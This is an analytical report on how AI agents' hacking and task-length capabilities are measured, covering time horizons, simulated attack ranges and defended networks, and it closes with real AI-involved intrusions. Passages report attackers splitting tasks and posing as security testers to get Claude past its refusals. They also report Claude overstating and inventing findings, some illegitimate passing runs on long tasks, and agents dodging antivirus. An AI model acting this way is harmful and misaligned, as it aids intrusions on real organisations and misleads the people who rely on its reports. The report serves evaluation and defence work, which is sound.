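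For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't grade. It asked them to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result, and is weak evidence of how well models do these other kinds of work.

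### Why long horizons are uncertain

Evaluators need tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

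*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows that a horizon estimate can change greatly when the data include few failures. The analysis first put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 150 minutes on questions that it had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The suite had few long tasks, so the analysis then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

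A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

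Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a METR review covering February and March 2026 found that at least 16% of the passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. An evaluator who relied only on the automatic check would have overestimated those agents.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

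ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias, which is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short and the doubling time would be wrong.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could grow quickly through the first range without any unusual improvement in the model's abilities.

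### Testing the constant failure rate

Ord's half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's curve doesn't assume a constant failure rate, so its published pairs of horizons can test this prediction. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which quotes METR's original results. The last row follows from METR's March analysis.

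| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | Published 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 51 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

The prediction is too high for all four models. GPT-5's row matches the *International AI Safety Report*'s figures for the best systems of late 2025.

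The table also suggests that the ratio is falling as models improve, but this may be an effect of the method. METR fits a curve in which a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Strong models do occasionally fail such tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

To see how much this matters, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as though it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose above 0.2.

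Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. If a task labelled as 20 minutes really takes an hour, an agent that fails it looks unreliable at short tasks.

METR tried to correct for these errors, using four different curves for Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon came out between 6.8 and 7.9 hours and its 80% horizon between 1.2 and 1.5 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was between 0.17 and 0.20. The correction is rough, because it adds artificial errors to the data and extrapolates back to what the result would be without any errors. Still, these ratios are close to those of o3 and GPT-5, so there is little support for a ratio of 0.32 and little evidence that newer models are becoming less reliable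 relative to their 50% horizon.

#### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The ratio is most likely low because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

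GPT-5's six attempts all had the same result on about two-thirds of those tasks. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, that would happen on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). Its 50% success rate at this length therefore came mostly from a mix of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't.

Zhao's point about mixtures of easy and hard tasks therefore applies to the ratio too. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate at length t is the average of the two:

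S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/15 min) + ½ × 2^(−t/10 h)

The agent's success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about 11 minutes and to 50% at about 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Failures on the hard tasks soon bring the rate below 80%, but successes on the easy ones keep it above 50% until tasks are much longer.

The low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a constant rate within a single task, but it shows that the rate can't be used to convert one horizon into another across varied tasks. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 0.32 would predict 80% reliability on tasks of nearly four hours, about three times as long as METR's estimate.

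### The UK institute's hacking horizons

AISI applies the same method to its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. The tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It mainly reports the 80% horizon.

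AISI gives each attempt a simple scaffold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. That budget is low compared with the up to 100 million tokens it allows on its simulated networks, where it finds that performance would probably improve with even more. AISI keeps these limits so that it can compare old and new models, and acknowledges that the results understate what the new ones can do.

Under these conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

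In November 2025, AISI calculated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months. The estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Two later models did far better than either trend predicted. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, a doubling every 4.7 months would have produced a horizon of about 45 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

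These scores mean the suite can no longer measure the models' limits. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the two models almost never failed at that length. AISI could still fit a curve, but with very wide error margins at the upper end. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

It is unclear how far the two models were above the trend. Only six tasks cover the range from 8 to 12 hours, and AISI has few records of how long people take to do them. If those six happened to suit AI models, the true horizon could be much shorter than estimated. AISI also said it was too early to tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Even so, the old estimates of what models can't do no longer hold, because a model that passes all the long tasks in a test is beyond the range the test can measure.

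### Lyptus Research's study

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, measured hacking horizons independently of AISI. The work began with Peters (2025), who found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025 and a doubling time of about five months. Peters combined five existing tests and gave models one attempt at each task.

Peters and colleagues recruited ten professional security practitioners to provide a human baseline for the larger study that followed. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of early 2026. Over that period, the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds to about three hours, doubling every 9.8 months. Since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months.

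The best models in the study were GPT-5.3 Codex, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 3.2 hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also reports that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models.

Each attempt in the main test had a budget of two million tokens. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of this gain may come from the second try, because a model sometimes succeeds at a task it failed before, even with the same budget. The researchers would need to rerun the failed tasks with two million tokens to separate the two effects. Even so, the change is large enough that a hacking horizon means little unless the token budget is reported with it.

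Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is a little longer than AISI's 4.7, which isn't surprising because the two organisations used different tasks, models and reliability levels. Their horizons also seem roughly compatible. If GPT-5.3 Codex's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, the same ratio as for the software tasks, it was about 37 minutes. Extending AISI's trend from Sonnet 4.5 gives about half an hour for the same month, February 2026.

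The first and second studies by Peters agree less well. At a doubling every five months, a rise in task length from 6 minutes to 3.1 hours would take about two years, but the studies were less than a year apart. Unless progress was far faster than either study found, much of the increase must come from differences in tasks, human completion times and test conditions. The doubling times are still close, at 5 and 5.7 months. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern in METR's software data, where the trend was much steadier than the task lengths themselves.

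Human times can also come from competitions. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a March 2025 hacking contest with more than 8,000 registered human teams. The best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. The researchers then calculated a horizon from the times of the top 1% of human teams. A competition provides far more human results than ten hired professionals can, but the horizon depends on which teams are used for comparison. The fastest teams spend less time on each challenge, so using their times gives a shorter horizon for the same AI performance.

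### What a single length hides

The main objection to time horizons is that they average over tasks that models find oddly easy or hard. For example, two models might be tested on two-hour hacking tasks, half of them web exploitation and half reverse engineering. One model succeeds half the time at both kinds of task, while the other always succeeds at web exploitation and never at reverse engineering. Both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but only the first could help an attacker who needs to reverse-engineer a program.

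AISI calls horizons "inexact predictors of performance" and notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. It still uses the measure because it indicates how much models can do on their own and shows the trend. AISI also considers human times more objective than other measures of difficulty.

Horizons are therefore much better for tracking progress than for predicting whether a model can do a particular job. If the tasks stay the same, their oddities affect every model's score, so a steep rise still means that models can do much more than before. But METR expects a single model's horizon to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer, so a horizon would have had no clear meaning.

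*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from real work inside OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models could complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about what AI can do. The comparison is weaker evidence against METR's measurements than this conclusion suggests, because the higher figures were extrapolated from a different capability index, not measured in METR's tests. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. Employees may ask for things that no model or person could deliver, which would further shorten the real-world horizon. But OpenAI reported that its models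 do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, so some of the gap is real.

Hacking puzzles have fixed targets, so they are among the most clearly defined tasks. A time horizon measured on them probably overstates how long an operation a model could carry out against an unfamiliar organisation, where it would first have to work out what to attack.

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons gives some indication of how uneven its performance is, which a single horizon can't show. If tasks of the same length were equally hard for a model, the gap would be smaller. But errors in the human times also widen the gap, and neither horizon shows which tasks the model fails. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon so that readers can see how well human time predicts difficulty for AI. For hacking, a breakdown by skill would be even more useful.

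More puzzles would extend the scale but would not test whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's simulated networks do test this, but AISI had only two of them when it published its time horizons, too few to calculate a horizon for whole attacks.

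## From single hacking puzzles to whole attacks on test networks

Evaluators measure hacking skill at two scales. Capture-the-flag challenges are self-contained puzzles that each test a single skill. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt an attack from start to finish.

Someone working on a hacking puzzle knows that it has a solution and roughly where to look. On a test network, or range, most machines don't help the attacker. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight such networks, in which 113 of the 156 machines play no part in the intended attack. An agent also has to carry what it finds from one machine to the next.

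### Expert puzzles but no complete attacks

Models became good at puzzles first. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Solutions to public puzzles can end up in training data, so Irregular also keeps a private set. On the hardest puzzles in that set, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Some of the rise came from better scaffolds for the later models.

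AISI saw a similar change. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. gentic.news reports 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so it is unclear which model was better.

In late 2025, the same skills were not enough for a whole attack. Irregular found that models wrote correct commands and proposed sensible next steps for a particular service, but lost track of the overall plan, the network's layout or what they had already tried. They often failed to find a way forward when a route was blocked, and they did worse as the chain of steps grew longer.

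GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of the expert puzzles, according to gentic.news, but in ten attempts it never completed AISI's test on a simulated corporate network.

### A scaffold that made up for weak execution

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, studied why AI agents failed in attacks on networks. They built 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each, including one based on the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. An attack counted as a success if the agent reached at least one critical target, such as a database of personal records. The best existing set-up they tried, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks.

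The researchers compared the agents' logs with worked solutions. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of what this set-up did was irrelevant to the attack. When it chose a useful task, it used the wrong commands 6% to 41% of the time. Such a mistake could keep an agent from finding the remaining steps of the attack, because it can't see what is behind a machine it fails to get into.

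The agents also filled their context with details they didn't need. In one attempt, Sonnet 4 ran 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text. One of those commands returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations.

Singer and colleagues then built a scaffold, Incalmo, that had the model choose among five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Ordinary software carried out each task with reliable tools. Other programs kept a record of the network and worked out possible routes to a target, and the model could look up both. With this scaffold, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model usage.

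The model had not changed, so most of its failures had come from work that software could do for it. Even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most of the networks with Incalmo. Results were poor when language models carried out the tasks instead of ordinary software, which is good evidence that execution was a serious weakness in 2025. These results are weaker evidence that the models could plan an attack, because the software that worked out routes did part of the planning.

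The score of 37 out of 40 also counts partial successes, since an agent could pass by reaching one database and missing the rest. The networks contained only known types of weakness, nobody defended them, and the people who designed them also designed the scaffold. But once people had written the missing skills into software, the model needed no human help during an attack. So even in 2025, a model's weakness in executing attacks was poor protection against them.

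### The Last Ones

The best record of how quickly the gap closed comes from The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the agent starts with access to the network. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack, and by April 2026 the estimate had risen to 20 hours.

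The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table adds results that AISI published in April.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

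Before Mythos Preview, the best single run had completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the AI Security Institute estimated that those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. The step count made the agents look closer to finishing than they were because the remaining steps were longer. They would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed steps.

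Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development, had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the increase from 3 completions to 6. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete, which makes a real improvement more likely.

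gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3. AISI's later count should take precedence, though it may be for a different version of the model, since The Decoder labels one of the newest curves on AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". Either way, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview performed about equally well, and a difference of one run in ten is too small to rank them.

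#### What more tokens bought

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. The AI Security Institute notes that this takes no technical skill, because the operator only has to let the agent run longer. Opus 4.6 probably gained the most, since a 59% increase from 9.8 steps is 15.6, which rounds to its average of 16 in the table.

If so, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps with ten times the tokens. By comparison, eighteen months of new models, from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, had added about eight steps at a fixed budget. An evaluator who tested only at 10 million tokens would have missed the gain from the larger budget.

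Progress was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. At six steps per tenfold increase, Opus 4.6 would have needed about 46 billion tokens per attempt to average all 32 steps. This figure is only illustrative, because the last steps may be harder than the earlier ones, but it suggests that more tokens alone would not have been a practical way for Opus 4.6 to complete the attack reliably. Mythos Preview completed the attack in some attempts with 100 million tokens.

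Better models also make better use of extra tokens. The Decoder reports that the performance of older models such as GPT-4o levels off early, while that of the newest models keeps climbing steeply beyond a million tokens. A larger budget mostly gives an agent more chances to notice a mistake and try something else, so it probably does little for one that keeps repeating the same mistake.

In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That result applies only to a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit.

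#### Where the attempts failed

The compounding formula gives an average success rate per step for these results. If all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first step the agent can't get past, then for Mythos Preview's 3 complete attacks in 10

p³² = 0.3, so p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 in 10 attempts, which implies a p of about 98.4%. The chance of getting stuck at any one step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%, which was enough to double the number of complete attacks.

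The formula also predicts how far an average attempt should get. An agent completes step 1 with chance p, steps 1 and 2 with chance p², and so on, so the expected number of completed steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p) ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of the total of about 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged nearly 18. If every step were equally hard, the failed attempts should have averaged about 12. They got further than that, which suggests that the failures were concentrated at a few hard steps later in the attack.

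Ten attempts are too few to be sure. Even if every step were equally hard, the average over ten attempts would typically vary by almost four steps in either direction, so an average of 22 is not very surprising.

The results for Opus 4.6 add some support. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps should get past step 22 in about a third of its attempts and complete the attack in about a fifth. But Opus 4.6 never completed it, and the best run in the original study stopped at step 22. If none of the ten attempts behind the average of 16 went further, the chance of that result with equally hard steps would be about 2%.

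A few hard steps could produce Mythos Preview's results. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 30 of an attack's 32 steps, but has only a 55% chance of getting past each of the other two, steps 15 and 25. It will complete about 30% of its attacks and average 22 steps per attack. If a newer version always gets past step 25, it will complete 55% of its attacks, although it has improved at only one step.

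The positions of these hard steps are invented, but the example shows why success on a range can rise suddenly. A model may improve at many steps with little effect on the number of attacks it completes, then start finishing them once it can do the step that was stopping it. It would therefore be risky to predict when a model will first complete an attack from a steady rise in the average number of steps it completes.

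### Cooling Tower and the industrial range

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that operate physical machinery. The attack has only seven steps, but the most recent models in AISI's study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4, and no attempt completed more than three.

The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower either. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial machinery. An early obstacle on a range can keep evaluators from seeing what a model could do later, just as one failed exploit kept Singer and colleagues' agents from seeing the rest of the network. Evaluators could avoid this by also starting some attempts partway through.

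AISI reported in May that the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. For a seven-step attack, that implies a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98.4% for the same checkpoint on The Last Ones, so it was about ten times as likely to get stuck at a step. Steps on one range can evidently be much harder than steps on another, so we can't use a model's per-step success rate on The Last Ones to predict its result on a different attack.

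### Zero Energy

Both ranges were small and weakly defended, and each contained a route the designers had planted for the agent to find. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a network without a planted route. Its designers had tried to make it secure, so any way in would be one they had missed.

Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers also used threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attacker might get in and what would stop them.

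| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

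In these results, the model succeeded on every try, which is much harder than completing an attack once, the result that made news in April. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a success rate below about 78% unlikely, though the model could still fail sometimes. If the attack had as many steps as The Last Ones, even a 78% chance of completing it would require the model to succeed at each step more than 99% of the time.

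GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that in late 2026, tests of single skills could still be a poor guide to how well a model would carry out a whole attack. In Irregular's short challenges, Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The two models were only six percentage points apart on network attacks, but their results on Zero Energy were at opposite extremes.

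The Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, according to Constantin. The institute had not seen agents do this on its ranges before. A year earlier, Irregular had named the cycle of observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it as the main thing models couldn't sustain in a realistic intrusion.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the people who built the range had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports.

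#### How much the caveats matter

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, which were meant to measure skill, not willingness to use it. This does not weaken the evidence about what the models can do, but it limits what the result implies about the public versions, which might refuse to take part in such an attack or be stopped by monitoring.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a stronger foothold at the start than the designers had intended. The runs are therefore weaker evidence that the model could have attacked the network as planned, and some of the time and cost figures may be too low.

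The error probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model, never succeeded on the same range, though it may have had the same extra access. Real networks also contain setup errors, but only new runs with this one fixed could show how much it helped. Until then, the perfect score applies only to a slightly easier network than the one the institute designed.

The most important caveat is that nobody was monitoring the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and the model could experiment and make mistakes throughout without consequences. On a monitored network, the same experiments might have alerted a defender long before the attack was complete.

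The time an attack takes then affects its chance of success. The table applies two invented detection rates to the reported times. It assumes that defenders have a fixed chance of noticing and stopping the agent each hour, and that the agent behaves exactly as it did when nobody was watching.

| Run on Zero Energy | Length | Chance of finishing at 2% detection per hour | Chance of finishing at 10% detection per hour |
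|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 42% | 1% |

Two models with perfect scores on an unwatched network could therefore perform very differently on a watched one. The real differences might be larger or smaller, because some actions are much easier to notice than others and an agent that knew about the monitoring could move more slowly and quietly. Its attack would take longer, but the hourly risk of detection would be lower.

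#### What the result implies about OpenAI's threshold

According to Constantin, the institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software maker doesn't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

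Zero Energy is evidence for the second, because the agents had to find their own route through a network that its builders had tried to secure. But it is a single simulated network, while the definition refers to hardened targets in general, and the extra access makes it a less convincing example. The result is much weaker evidence on whether the models can find zero-days across many real systems.

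Irregular had reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different tests and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Still, the same model later succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so the September finding is no longer a good reason to assume that a well-designed network will stop it.

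### Tests with defenders

AISI's ranges have not yet shown how the best models perform against active defenders. In April, AISI warned that its networks lacked defenders and defensive tools, so it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Liu and colleagues had already included some defenses in the tests they published in June 2026. Some of their eight networks run antivirus software that blocks common attack tools. Others contain honeypots, decoy machines that ordinary users have no reason to touch, so any contact with one is suspicious. In some networks, an AI agent watches for signs of attack, such as repeated failed logins, and responds to them. Some machines also restart from time to time, which can cut off an attacker who has not arranged a way back in.

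The researchers tested six combinations of model and scaffold. Each agent received only the address of its starting machine, and had up to 500 actions and two hours to take over as much of the network as it could. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15.0%. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials, which the researchers left out of its score.

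GPT-5.5 often failed the same tasks in all three runs. If it had an independent 31.7% chance at every task in each run, it would have completed about 68% of the tasks at least once, but it completed 43.9%. The best agents took over almost everything in some networks and never got beyond the starting machine in others. Liu and colleagues also saw large differences between runs. GPT-5.5 once failed to break into a service with a standard hacking toolkit, then succeeded in another run by writing its own program.

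The agents were better at getting past automatic blocking than at avoiding detection. When antivirus software deleted a program they had installed, they could change it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Antivirus software alone might not have stopped them, but a defender who read the alerts would have had many chances to notice them.

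Many failures had little to do with the defences. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with no useful weakness. In one network, they took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords they needed to reach the next system. When Liu and colleagues gave more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, which suggests that finding a way through the network was a large part of the difficulty.

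These results can't be compared directly with those from The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The two-hour limit would have ruled out every successful run that GPT-6.2 Astra made on Zero Energy. One of the weaker agents averaged 111 of its 120 minutes, so the limit probably cut some attempts short. The networks also differ in size and layout, so comparing their overall scores doesn't isolate the effect of the defenders. To measure that effect, evaluators would have to run the same agent on the same network with the defences on and off.

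GPT-5.5 is also no longer one of the strongest models. The closest evidence for a newer one comes from Irregular's short challenges in evading detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of these, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had improved at everything else in the same set. If an attack needed five acts of evasion, each with an independent 52% chance of success, the agent would get through all five about 4% of the time. In practice, some defences are probably much easier for it to evade than others, so its chances would depend heavily on which ones a network used.

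This is the best available reason to think that GPT-6 Astra would do worse on a defended version of Zero Energy, but it does not measure how much worse. Irregular's test also did not cover the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

Adding defenders also makes results from a range harder to interpret. An agent may fail because the attack was beyond it or because the defender was unusually good, and it may succeed only because the defender was weak. The score depends on both the agent and the defender, so evaluators need to report who or what was defending and how quickly it responded.

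Realistic defensive software can also make it harder to compare an older model with a newer one. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes how commercial products for detecting and responding to attacks on individual machines now contain autonomous AI components. Outsiders can't see how these products reach a decision, and a test network that uses one may not respond the same way each time. Simple, fixed defences would make the comparison fairer, but a model that beat them might still fail against the products that companies use.

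## What AI agents have done in real intrusions

AI agents broke into real systems in at least six cases between September 2025 and July 2026. In one case, people used the agents to spy on companies and governments. In the other five, AI companies were testing their models' hacking skills and had not meant them to attack real systems. AISI had a similar incident in its tests, but the attacks failed.

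### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

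People chose the targets, and Claude worked on every stage after that. It mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers claimed to be employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

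Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, authorised the use of stolen passwords on other machines, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a database for 2 to 6 hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the results.

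If the longer reviews went with the longer sessions, people account for 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. Anthropic puts their share of the effort in the whole campaign at 10% to 20%. The difference may come from the time people spent choosing targets and preparing the operation, but the company doesn't explain how it measured effort.

The attackers' scaffold tracked each attack's progress and combined the results of many sessions, which agents tended to do badly in 2025. Claude also wrote files listing the machines, passwords and data it had found, so an operation could resume after an interruption without anyone reconstructing it. In the Incalmo experiments on test networks, similar record-keeping by software helped turn a weak attacker into a strong one.

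Claude was least reliable when it reported its own results. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Reviews of two to ten minutes seem too short for careful checking. Some checks may have been quick, since trying a password takes seconds. The operators may also have done some of the checking outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it. If so, people did more of the work than Anthropic estimated.

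The group also didn't need Claude to succeed against every target. It apparently failed against most of the 30 organisations, but a spy agency can gain a lot from breaking into a few valuable ones.

Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the account. The report contains no code, network recordings or indicators of compromise (technical traces that other organisations could use to look for the same intruder). Critics also asked why a Chinese state group would run a secret operation through an American company's service when it could have used Chinese models.

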